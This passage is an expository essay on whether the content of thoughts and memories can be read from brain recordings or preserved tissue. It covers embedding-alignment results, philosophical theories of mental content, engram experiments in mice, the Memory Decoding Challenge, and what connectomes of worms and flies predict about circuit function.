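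Accuracy fell sharply under less favourable conditions. With medical records, it was as low as 1% for some pairs of models. In pairings with CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. For one pair of text models, accuracy fell from 92% with a million embeddings from the unknown model to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. A later system, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), translates embeddings with linear transformations.

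Brain reading would need a similar source of labels. Jha and colleagues could run any text through their own model and see its embedding, and they knew that the hidden documents were in English. If the stranger had aligned the woman's brain with another unlabelled brain, he might have learned that her pattern Q corresponds to someone else's pattern 12, but not that either pattern is about dogs.

He would also have to pick someone who knows similar things. A person who has never visited the woman's town has no pattern for its church, so the best match might be a church somewhere else. The method produces a best match whether or not a correct one exists. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture about a universal structure to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, and two people's lives don't meet that condition.

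### Could the same activity have different content?

In 1975, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, an Earth man and his double on Twin Earth could have had identical brain activity (if we ignore the water in their bodies). Yet the Earth man's thoughts about water were about H₂O and his double's were about XYZ, a difference that no recording of their brains would show. This is the best-known argument for externalism, the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

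The same point applies to the church. If the woman had a double in an identical town, each would be thinking of the church in her own town, and the stranger could not tell from the recording which church the thought was about.

Defenders of narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the head, reply that the twins' thoughts have something in common, since both men think of a clear liquid that falls as rain. In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) find this kind of content intuitively plausible because the contents of our minds seem to stay with us whatever our surroundings. A decoder that produced "left at the church" from either woman's brain would be right about this shared content.

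The American philosopher Fred Dretske defined content in terms of information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal r carries the information that something is F if

P(F | r, k) = 1 and P(F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. Her pattern carries the information that the church is in front of her if, given that background knowledge, the pattern never occurs without the church. This is a fact about the relation between her brain and the town, so the stranger would need data on both.

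Information alone has trouble explaining mistakes. If the same pattern also occurs when the woman sees the town hall at dusk, we want to say she has mistaken the town hall for the church. But the pattern carries only the information that one or the other is there, so by this standard she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Dretske and others proposed solutions, but *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that philosophers still disagree about how much progress those solutions made.

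In a related case from Baker and colleagues, someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the scene at first reaches left for an object on the right. Her visual activity carries as much information about the object's position as it would without the glasses, so the amount of information doesn't explain why she reaches the wrong way.

### What the brain's history adds

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains mistakes through biological function. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving things, including pellets thrown by an experimenter. Frogs have this reflex because it helped their ancestors catch food. In Millikan's theory, the signal that triggers it therefore represents food, and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Such theories, called teleosemantic theories, also apply to functions an animal acquires by learning.

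Someone who accepts teleosemantics needs to know what a mechanism evolved or learned to do, but even a complete history of the mechanism might not settle what its signals represent. Philosophers who agree about how the frog evolved still disagree about whether its signal represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing.

In a thought experiment by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate has no ancestors and has never learned anything. In Millikan's theory, content depends on this kind of history, so the duplicate's brain states have no content at first. Yet a decoder trained on the original man would work equally well on the duplicate. Critics find this strange and take it as a reason to reject the theory. Defenders can reply that the decoder's labels come from the original man's history, so its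 success on the duplicate doesn't show that the duplicate has thoughts about the same things.

### Fodor and Lepore's reply to Churchland

Churchland claimed that Laakso and Cottrell's method had answered his critics. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that the method compares the wrong kind of space. Its axes measure the activity of a network's units, whereas the axes of a space of meanings measure properties, such as the width of a nose. If we replaced nose width with the person's weight, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. Churchland would therefore have to show that matching the states of two brains also matches their meanings.

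According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland had come to accept that the axes of the space get their meaning from causal relations with the world. They ask why the concept of a dog can't get its meaning from dogs in the same way. If it can, we don't need its position in the space to explain its meaning.

They also doubt that similar concepts are enough. One person may know that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara, and the theory doesn't specify how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. A very small difference can matter, since a landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without. A close match can still get the facts wrong, as when Tang's decoder turned a request for a cigarette into an offer of beer.

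The much later vec2vec results answer part of this criticism. They show that the relations between states can be enough to match texts by meaning, without anyone knowing what the axes represent. But all the models had learned from human writing about the same world, so the results don't show that relations would have any meaning without that world.

### Structure that the brain uses

The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines internal structure with function in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). In his account, a state can have content because it correlates with something in the world, or because the relations between states match relations in the world. Either way, the system must use that correlation or match to carry out a task, and evolution, learning or the system's own survival must have stabilised that task.

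Suppose a woman's place cells for neighbouring streets are strongly connected to each other, so that the connections match the layout of the town. The connections represent the layout if her brain uses them to plan a route, but even an exact match would represent nothing if her brain never used it.

Shea's theory explains why an alignment is useful evidence but not proof. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to compare artificial networks by the structural relations that theories like Shea's depend on. In a brain, researchers would also have to change the connections and see whether the animal got lost.

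### Is neural activity a code at all?

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, gives three arguments that talk of a neural code is misleading. Such talk suggests that brain activity is like an encrypted message, and that a reader only has to find the key.

One problem is that the supposed code depends on details of the experiment. The first of the two mixed neurons in the earlier table fires at 15 spikes a second when the woman should turn right at the church. If researchers tested her only at the church, they might conclude that this rate means "turn right". At the bank, the same rate means "go straight on". The researchers know which landmark they used, but they can't tell it from the firing rate.

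Brette also points out that a code carries information only for someone who already knows what its symbols refer to. A researcher can check the brain activity against the picture on the screen, but the brain has only its own signals, so it must learn about the world from how its sensory input changes as it acts. His third objection is that spikes cause other events at particular moments, whereas a firing rate is a number that researchers calculate over a period they choose. He therefore calls the coding metaphor "disconnected from the causal structure of the brain" (quoted in Thompson, *Commentary on Brette*).

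Brette's article drew 27 published commentaries. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019) agrees that coding is not enough, at least as a guide to building an AI that learns to pursue goals in a changing environment. Brette defended his position in *Neural coding* (2019), where he calls the coding view "the bureaucratic model of the brain".

His first objection is strong against labels for single neurons but weaker against labels for whole populations, because the second neuron in that table removes the ambiguity. The experiment might still have left something unvaried, but recording more neurons in more situations would reduce the problem.

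Baker and colleagues offer a possible answer to the objection about symbols by comparing the retina's output to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only to someone with the key. The rest of a person's brain can use her retina's output, even though an outsider with a simpler decoder cannot. Her brain doesn't need a list of what each pattern means if it has developed so that each pattern has a useful effect. Salzman's experiment on monkeys also shows that neurons with a known preference can affect behaviour. Brette is right that a correlation doesn't show this, but some research on neural coding goes beyond correlation.

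### What a decoder would need from outside

These theories have different consequences for someone trying to read a brain. The last column of the table shows whether, under each theory, the obstacle is a lack of data or a problem of principle that no recording of the brain could overcome.

| View | What the reader needs besides the recording | Principle or data? |
|---|---|---|
| Churchland | A labelled system that has learned similar things | Data, unless several matchings fit equally well |
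| Putnam | What the person's surroundings contain | Principle |
| Dretske | When each pattern occurs, and what is present at the time | Principle, for the brain recording alone |
| Millikan | What the brain's mechanisms evolved or learned to do | Principle, and some of the history may be lost |
| Shea | The person's tasks, how they became stable and which relations her brain uses | Principle, for the brain recording alone |
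| Brette | The conditions of the recording, and how actions change what the person senses | Partly data, but there may be no fixed code to find |

A neuroscientist can usually find out where the person lives and what she is looking at, so the obstacle the stranger faces in principle need not be a problem in practice. Externalism explains why decoders need labels, but it doesn't imply that they must fail.

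The stranger's recording might also contain more about the outside world than it first appears. A complete recording would include the signals from the woman's eyes, and the stranger could use what scientists know about human vision to reconstruct some of what she saw. If the recording covered the years when she learned her way around, he might be able to read the street signs and look up the town. If it covered only an hour she spent sitting at home with her eyes closed, planning her walk, he might work out that she meant to turn left at a church, but probably not which church.

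## Reading a stored memory from preserved brain tissue

The woman still knows the way to the bakery while she is asleep, so her brain must store the route in a form that doesn't depend on her neurons' activity at that moment. Some heart operations provide stronger evidence. Surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain falls electrically silent, yet the patient's long-term memories survive. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, take this as a sign that long-term memories depend on stable physical structure. Neuroscientists call the lasting physical trace of a particular memory an engram. If engrams are stable structures, it might be possible to read one from a dead brain.

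### Tagging the cells of a memory

A neuron that has just been very active briefly switches on a gene called *Fos*. Researchers use this to mark the cells that were active while a mouse was learning something:

1. They genetically alter the mouse so that *Fos* also switches on a gene they have added, such as one for a light-sensitive protein. This works only during a period that they control with a drug.
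2. During that period, they put the mouse in an unfamiliar box and give it mild shocks to the feet, a procedure called contextual fear conditioning. A mouse that remembers the shocks freezes when it returns to the box.
3. They end the period, so that few cells other than those active around the time of training carry the protein.
4. Days later, they shine light into the brain through an optical fibre to make the tagged cells fire. With a different protein, the light silences them.

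In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues used light to reactivate tagged cells in the hippocampus of mice. Trained mice froze when the light came on, even though they were in a different box where nothing bad had happened. In other mice, the researchers tagged the cells that were active in a harmless box and gave the shocks somewhere else. Light did not make these mice freeze, so the freezing depended on which cells the light activated. Silencing tagged cells disrupts normal recall. According to Murthy, Somatakis and colleagues in *Arc-driven mGRASP highlights CA1 to CA3 synaptic engrams* (2023), neuroscientists regard such cells as cellular engrams because manipulating them can create or erase memories.

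These experiments locate a memory and show that the tagged cells can cause the behaviour that goes with it, which a decoder alone cannot do. But the researchers know what the memory is about only because they trained the mouse. A colleague who didn't know a tagged mouse's history could switch on the light, see the mouse freeze and conclude that it was afraid. She could not tell whether it had learned to fear a box, a tone or a smell, and she would have inferred even the fear from its behaviour, not its cells. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, note that such methods use behaviour as a proxy for memory. They defend the methods as a way to find causes, but argue that on their own they leave the field with plenty of data and little understanding.

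In one case, researchers have written a memory whose content they chose. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, stimulated the nerve cells that detect a particular odour together with a pathway for reward or aversion. The mice had never smelled the odour, but afterwards they approached or avoided it. The experiment worked because those nerve cells all carry the same odour receptor and send their signals to the same place in every mouse, so the researchers knew where to find the cells for that odour. Nobody has a comparable map for finding the cells that store a memory of a town's streets.

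### The synapses of an engram

Switching tagged cells on with light doesn't show what learning changed in them. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, looked for those changes with an electron microscope. They tagged cells with an enzyme that produces a dark stain visible in the images, rather than with a light-sensitive protein. Thirty minutes after the shocks, they gave the mice the drug that permits tagging. About 9% of cells in CA3 and CA1, two areas of the hippocampus, were tagged, compared with about 2.5% without training.

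A week later, they preserved the brains and imaged the region where axons, the output fibres of neurons, run from CA3 to cells in CA1. They used three mice that had received shocks and two that had explored the same box without being shocked. Each block of tissue had the volume of a cube less than a twentieth of a millimetre wide and contained about 200,000 synapses. Software traced the cells' membranes and synapses, and the team measured a few thousand of the synapses in detail.

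At most of these synapses, a swelling on the axon, called a bouton, meets a spine, a tiny bump on the receiving cell. Cells tagged in CA3 had not connected preferentially to cells tagged in CA1, even though the psychologist Donald Hebb's well-known rule of learning, that cells that fire together wire together, predicts that they would. About 85% of the boutons on tagged axons contacted untagged cells, and untagged axons had much the same pattern of connections. Tagged and untagged cells also had similar numbers of boutons and spines.

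Most boutons contact one spine, but boutons that contact several were about 1.6 times as common on tagged axons as on untagged ones. Among these, 26% of those on tagged axons reached more than two spines, compared with 11% on untagged axons. The boutons of tagged axons were also nearly twice as large, and the spines they contacted were about 1.3 times as large. Uytiepo and colleagues found none of these differences in the mice that had explored the box without shocks.

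Unlike Uytiepo's team, other teams have found that engram cells connect preferentially with each other. *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* cites repeated imaging of living mice in which engram cells in CA3 and CA1 were preferentially connected even before training, and formed new synapses with each other after it. Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that cells might first wire together as Hebb proposed and then reorganise, but they can't test this because they have images from only one time point. The extra contacts are also in doubt, because Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* that boutons with many contacts became less common after the same kind of training.

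Even if all of Uytiepo's findings hold up, they don't reveal the memory's content. They are average differences between two groups of synapses whose sizes overlap a great deal, so nobody could pick out the tagged cells by synapse size alone. All the shocked mice also learned to fear the same box, so the results don't show whether fear of a different box would have looked different. To learn what a synapse contributes to the memory, a reader would need to know what the cells on both sides of it respond to. The images don't show that, and most of the axons in such a small block come from cells outside it.

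At best, someone could use these measurements to tell that a mouse had been through something unpleasant, and even that conclusion would be risky with data from five animals.

### The Memory Decoding Challenge

Aspirational Neuroscience offers a $100,000 prize to the first group that decodes a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections. Kenneth Hayworth, who is also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, founded the community.

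In *The Memory Decoding Challenge*, Zeleznikow-Johnston gives examples of what the organisers would count as non-trivial. One is the song of a zebra finch. Each male composes his own song as he grows up, and a team could win by working out a dead bird's song from the parts of its brain that process sound or control movement. Another is the particular path that a rat had learned through a maze. A complete emulation of an animal that reproduced what it had learned would also count, but the organisers want the prize to be winnable without one. Large muscles show that an animal exercised often, and scars in the brain show an old injury, but these would not count because they reveal little about the animal's complex behaviour or experiences.

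The boundary is less clear for simpler memories. *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, an earlier document about the awards by Hayworth, describes a mouse's fear of a sound as a simple but non-trivial memory. If a team could tell only that a mouse had learned to fear some sound, it would have recovered one fact that it had a 50% chance of guessing. Identifying the sound would be far more impressive.

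The organisers have also given $25,000 awards for partial advances, in 2019, 2023 and 2025. One went to Holler and colleagues for *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, which found that the strength of a synapse rises in proportion to its size. A reader can therefore use the size seen under a microscope to estimate how strongly one cell affects the next. Another went to Choi and colleagues for *Synaptic correlates of associative fear memory in the lateral amygdala*, which found that engram cells in the amygdala, a region that helps attach emotions to experiences, form stronger connections with each other than with other cells. Neither paper decodes a memory, but they help a reader measure the strength of connections and guess where to look.

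Nobody had won the main prize by December 2025, when the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) said someone might win it within a few years. The foundation helps run the challenge and promotes whole brain emulation, so its optimism is unsurprising. *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* (Middlebrooks, 2025) records a November 2025 meeting where five experts discussed the obstacles. One is proofreading, the slow work of checking and correcting the connections that software has traced. Participants also had trouble agreeing on what the prize requires. They asked how to set a threshold for "non-trivial", and whether a winner must also find the circuits that the animal uses to read the memory. The organisers have since begun to write example studies that would qualify.

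### What a convincing demonstration would require

No team has published such a demonstration, but a maze experiment might go like this:

1. Build a maze with five forks and let each rat learn one of the 32 possible routes, chosen at random. Wiring that all rats share then can't give the answer away.
2. Check that each rat remembers its route, and preserve its brain.
3. Image all the tissue that might hold the route, trace the connections and correct the errors.
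4. Estimate the strength of each synapse from its size.
5. Work out a rule that turns a map of connections into a route, either from a theory of how the hippocampus stores routes or from rats whose routes are known.
6. Apply the rule to new brains, without knowing those rats' routes, and record the answers before anyone reveals the right ones.

A guess at the route would be right once in 32 attempts. Three correct guesses in a row would happen only once in 32,768, so reading the routes correctly from a few brains would convince most sceptics. The analysts would need to work from the map alone. If they could see which cells a drug had tagged during training, or that the rat had larger muscles on one side, some of their success might come from those clues rather than from the map.

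The third step is enormous but needs no new idea, whereas nobody knows how to do the fifth. Researchers can train an fMRI decoder on stories and pictures they have chosen, but they can't collect training examples from a dead rat. The known examples have to come from other rats, whose neurons are as hard to match one to one as people's are. Preservation does at least stop representational drift.

Without known examples, an analyst might use a theory. Suppose place cells for neighbouring spots in the maze are more strongly connected to each other. The analyst could then arrange the cells so that strongly connected ones lie side by side, and the result might look like a map of the maze, with the rat's route as the most strongly connected path. She would still not know whether the map was mirrored, because a maze and its mirror image have the same spots next to each other. The same connections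 would fit either a left or a right turn at the first fork. To tell which was correct, she would have to follow the connections to cells whose role she already knew, such as those that turn the rat's body to the left.

Birdsong may be easier to read because the pathway that produces it ends at the muscles of the bird's vocal organ, and anatomists can find out which muscle each nerve reaches. An analyst might work backwards from these connections to the order in which the muscles contract, but would still have to infer how the circuit behaves from its wiring.

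### What neuroscientists expect

Nobody knows whether the prize can be won even in principle. In a 2016 review, prominent memory researchers declared a "clear consensus" that engrams are stored in specific sets of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 to find out whether this consensus existed.

In one survey, 70.5% of those who answered agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular details or structures inside cells. But only 45.6% agreed that, with sufficiently advanced science, someone could in principle read at least one specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of an animal's whole brain, and 32.1% disagreed. So at least about a quarter of the sample appears to think that memories lie mainly in connections but did not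 agree that anyone could read one from a snapshot.

The snapshot in this question was also much more detailed than the map in the prize, since it included the brain's structure down to individual biomolecules. The 45.6% figure therefore does not show that nearly half of these neuroscientists think a map of synapses would be enough. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked which features a reader would have to measure, a majority included the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules.

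Respondents could also choose several answers about what a reader might need besides the snapshot. The most common, chosen by 46.5%, was a recording of changing brain activity, while 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states, and 37.0% chose information about what it sensed and how it moved. The choice of experiences and mental states fits the view of philosophers who think that content depends partly on the thinker's history, but the survey didn't ask about philosophy. A respondent might have thought only that knowing the maze would help a reader find the route.

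The survey's respondents then considered a real preservation method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with a chemical and stores it at very low temperature. Their median estimate of the probability that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, if the procedure had worked perfectly, was 41%. The answers formed two peaks, one near 10% and the other near 75%, so the median seems to reflect disagreement more than a shared opinion. Respondents also tended to expect others to give estimates close to their own.

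Survey respondents gave a median probability of 40% to a whole brain emulation reproducing the original animal's memories if researchers had only the preserved brain and recordings from other members of the species. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's cells before it died. The table gives the median years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse or human.

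| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These figures come from a small and unusual part of the field. The team invited researchers who had published on engrams or related topics, and people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 12.1% of the first group and 7.3% of the second responded, despite offers of $75 and $20 respectively, and about a quarter of those who began did not finish. Of the 312 respondents, 279 came from the COSYNE group. The engram researchers, whose opinion might seem most relevant, gave a lower median probability for decoding a preserved brain (30% compared with 50%), but only 25 of them completed the survey, so the difference could easily be chance.

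The survey's creators also have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and McKenzie and Zeleznikow-Johnston have written in favour of preserving dying people's brains in the hope of reviving them. Zeleznikow-Johnston also co-hosted the Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025), a discussion of candidates for the awards. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and the invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for preservation had no special reason to reply. But respondents had to imagine perfect preservation, which real patients would rarely get, and some called their own answers "wild speculation".

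### Gallistel's case for molecules

The American cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel thinks most neuroscientists are looking for memories in the wrong place. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), he and Adam Philip King start from what animals can do. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight home, so it must have kept track of how far it has gone and in which direction. Gallistel and King conclude that the ant's brain stores numbers and does arithmetic with them. The woman may do something similar if she remembers that the bakery is 300 metres from the church.

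Gallistel argues that the strength of a synapse is a poor way to store a number, because too many things affect it. In an invented example, an animal learns how long after a tone a shock will come. Each time the two occur together, a synapse grows stronger by 1 divided by the delay in seconds. Ten shocks at a delay of two seconds raise its strength by 10 × ½ = 5, and 20 shocks at four seconds raise it by the same amount, 20 × ¼ = 5. The rest of the brain can't recover the delay from that strength. The same problem arises whenever different experiences leave a synapse with the same strength.

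A molecule inside the cell could avoid this problem. Each position in a strand of DNA or RNA holds one of four bases, so a strand of ten bases has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. Such molecules are small and can last a long time, and cells already have the machinery to read them. Gallistel proposes that neurons store what they learn in molecules like these, and that synapses mainly carry signals between neurons.

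His most striking evidence comes from *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues, 2014). In ferrets, the team repeatedly stimulated two sets of fibres, one a fixed time after the other, that lead to a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum. The cell learned to pause its firing after the first stimulus, around when the second was due. The first stimulus contained no clue to the delay, and the cell still timed its pause after the team had blocked signals from neighbouring inhibitory neurons. The timer therefore seems to be inside the cell. Hayworth, who expects synapses to hold most memories, cites the study as a possible exception.

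A memory may also have a chemical component that can be transferred between animals. Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave sea slugs a series of shocks, which made them withdraw for longer when touched. They then took RNA from the slugs' nervous systems and injected it into slugs that had received no shocks. These slugs also withdrew for longer.

Both results have narrower explanations. The donor slugs had learned only to react more strongly, so their RNA might have made the recipients' neurons more excitable without carrying any record of what had happened to the donors. The Purkinje cell did learn something specific, but a delay of a fraction of a second is much simpler than a route through a town, and a chain of chemical reactions at the synapse could time it without any molecule whose sequence represents a number. Gallistel's theory also requires that a pattern of spikes write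 a number into a molecule and that a neuron read it back quickly enough for the animal to decide which way to turn. Nobody has shown how either could happen.

Defenders of synapses can also answer the arithmetic argument, because a brain need not store a number in a single synapse. Suppose some cells fire two seconds after the tone and others four. If learning strengthens only the synapses of cells that are firing when the shock arrives, the delay can be read from which synapses are strong, and how often it occurred from their strength. Gallistel and King object that a brain would need an impractical number of cells to cover every value and combination it might have to remember. Their objection is weaker if the brain uses populations of cells with mixed responses, which can represent many combinations with far fewer cells than if each cell stood for one value.

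*Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (Ryan, Roy and colleagues, 2015) complicates the choice. The team gave mice shocks in a box, then a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The mice no longer froze in the box, and their engram cells lacked the stronger synapses that normally follow learning. Yet the mice froze when the team activated those cells with light. Gallistel can take this as evidence that synaptic strength does not store the memory. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the memory lies in which engram cells connect to each other, a pattern they found had survived the drug. If they are right, a map of connections might still hold the route even if the sizes of the synapses were misleading.

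Both sides could also be partly right. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list other candidates besides synapses and molecules like RNA, including the channels that make a neuron more or less excitable, the insulation around axons and the mesh of proteins outside the cells. Several of these might work together or each store the same information. In genetics, three bases in a row specify one building block of a protein, but according to the survey paper, neuroscientists have not agreed on an equivalent unit for memory.

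If Gallistel is right, a static map of synapses could never be enough to win the prize, but a preserved brain might still contain the memories. Scientists expect aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation to keep proteins and RNA in place as well as synapses. Anyone trying to read the memories would need instruments that could sequence molecules inside single cells throughout the brain. Even if they found a strand of RNA that stood for 300, they could not tell from the strand alone whether the number meant the metres from the church to the bakery, the steps to the woman's front door or something else. They would have to find out how the cell and the cells it connects to use the number.

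## What a wiring diagram tells us about a circuit's function

Reading a particular memory from a map of synapses, called a connectome, may be too ambitious for now, but it would still be useful to learn from the map what a circuit does, such as detecting movement or driving a muscle. Neuroscientists can test how well this works because they have mapped the nervous system of a worm, the whole brain of a fruit fly and a cubic millimetre of a mouse's cortex.

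### What a connectome shows and leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons a piece of tissue contains and where they form synapses. The images used to make it also show the shape of each cell and the size of each synapse, but predicting what the circuit will do requires more information.

| What a reader needs to know | What a connectome provides |
|---|---|
| Which cells connect | Nearly all the contacts, once people have corrected the tracing |
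| How strong each connection is | The number and size of its synapses, but not the voltage change they cause |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Sometimes a good guess, from the type of cell |
| How easily a cell fires, and for how long | Very little, because this depends on ion channels in the cell's membrane |
| What neuromodulators are doing (chemicals that change how cells and synapses behave) | Nothing about which are present at a given moment |
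| Which signals travel outside synapses | Almost nothing |

It can be hard to tell whether a connection excites or inhibits, even with good chemical data. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that many mammalian neurons release both exciting and inhibiting transmitters. It also describes a worm neuron, AFD, that has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY but excites it because AFD also releases a neuropeptide.

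A circuit's behavior can depend on the strength of its synapses, which a synapse count doesn't include. Suppose a cell that responds to the church makes five synapses on a cell that starts a left turn. The second cell fires if its voltage rises 15 millivolts above its resting level. If each synapse adds 2 millivolts, the total is 10 and the cell doesn't fire. If each adds 4, the total is 20 and it does. The woman walks past the church in the first case and turns left in the second, but a map that counts synapses shows five in both.

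Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so measuring their size might distinguish the two cases. Size would not help if the difference were in the second cell. With different ion channels, that cell might fire at 8 millivolts, and then even the weak connection would make her turn.

Some neurons' responses are harder to predict. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) uses a model neuron that is silent until another cell inhibits it. When the inhibition ends, the neuron rebounds and keeps firing indefinitely. Someone who knew only that the connection was inhibitory would probably have expected it to suppress firing.

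### One rhythm from many circuits

Prinz and colleagues modelled the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order, about every 1.5 seconds in the lobster. Neuroscientists already knew which cells connect to which. The simulations tested how precisely the connection strengths and cell properties have to be set.

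The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven inhibitory synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, starting from zero, and made five or six versions of each neuron with different ion channels. Then they simulated every combination:

5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits produced the three bursts in the right order. A stricter test required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included every combination of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in the real animal.

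Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when structurally different circuits produce the same function. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason to expect it. A circuit that produces a rhythm has many more adjustable properties than the rhythm has features, so many different settings will produce the same rhythm.

Degeneracy makes it hard to infer a circuit from its rhythm, but a full description of the circuit, including its cells, still determines what it does. Another result from the same simulations is more worrying for someone working from a connectome. Circuits with identical synaptic strengths produced very different rhythms when their neurons had different ion channels. In one circuit, a single cell fired steadily while the other two were silent, and in another, all three burst in the correct order. Even a perfect map that included the strength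 of every synapse would not have distinguished these two circuits.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether databases of simulated circuits can settle how much real circuits vary, but measurements in real animals do show considerable variation. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the important properties of these circuits differ two- to sixfold. The simulated circuits varied much more, with the strongest synapses more than 30 times as strong as the weakest ones above zero. Still, a twofold difference is enough to change what a cell does, as it separated turning from not turning in the church example. Calabrese (2018), in *Inconvenient Truth to Principle of Neuroscience*, says it is broadly accepted that similar activity can have very different causes.

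Researchers can expose some of the hidden differences by stressing the circuit. According to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, crustacean circuits that normally produce the same rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures, which a recording made only under normal conditions would have missed.

### The worm, four decades after its map

Neuroscientists finished the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly that later work had to fill. The worm should be close to an ideal case for inferring function from wiring, because researchers can recognise the same neurons in every animal and the connections differ little between individuals.

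Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the spread of signals. In genetically altered worms, they used light to excite one neuron every 30 seconds and calcium imaging to record the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those tested, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass their strict statistical test.

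Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several connections apart, so the wiring clearly matters. But in many directly connected pairs, exciting one neuron consistently had no effect on the other.

Signals can also take indirect routes, so comparing each pair of neurons only with its direct connection is not quite fair. Randi and colleagues built a simulation that sent signals along every path in the connectome. They took the connection strengths from synapse counts and estimated from gene activity which connections excite and which inhibit. The predictions had an R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, of below zero, meaning they were worse than assuming the same average response for every pair.

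Next they let a computer choose the strength and sign of each connection to best match the measurements, without adding any connections to the map. The match improved but was still poor. If the simulation was otherwise realistic, some signals must have travelled by routes that the map does not show.

One such route is the fluid between cells. Neurons can release neuropeptides that drift to other neurons instead of crossing a synapse. When the team repeated the experiment in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better, but still badly. They also tested the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. Exciting RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent. A search of all the data found 53 pairs of neurons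 that appeared to communicate only this way, some in less than a second.

The poor score partly reflects the simulation's assumptions, such as how quickly a neuron reacts to its input, but the results for RID and for the silent connected pairs do not depend on the simulation. The worms were also unusual, because the genetic changes slowed their crawling to a fifth of normal speed or less, and the researchers held them still during the recordings. It is harder to say what the results imply for larger animals. Mammals have neuropeptides too, but Randi and colleagues note that drifting signals may be slower, weaker or more local in a bigger brain.

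The measured responses were the best predictor of which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms. Raw synapse counts predicted this poorly, and the simulation based on the connectome did a little better.

### Predicting activity in the fly's visual system

A connectome can be much more useful when researchers also know what the circuit is for. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects movement. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, taken from electron microscope maps. Data on which transmitters and receptors the cells produce showed whether each connection excites or inhibits.

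The researchers still did not know how quickly each cell reacts, what its resting voltage is or how much effect one synapse has. To reduce the number of unknowns, they assumed that all cells of a type share the same properties, and that ten synapses between two types of cell are exactly twice as strong as five. That left 734 numbers to estimate, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

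The researchers set the 734 numbers by training the network on video shown to its model eye. A computer adjusted the numbers until a simple program could tell from the network's activity how each part of the scene was moving. The training used no recordings from real flies.

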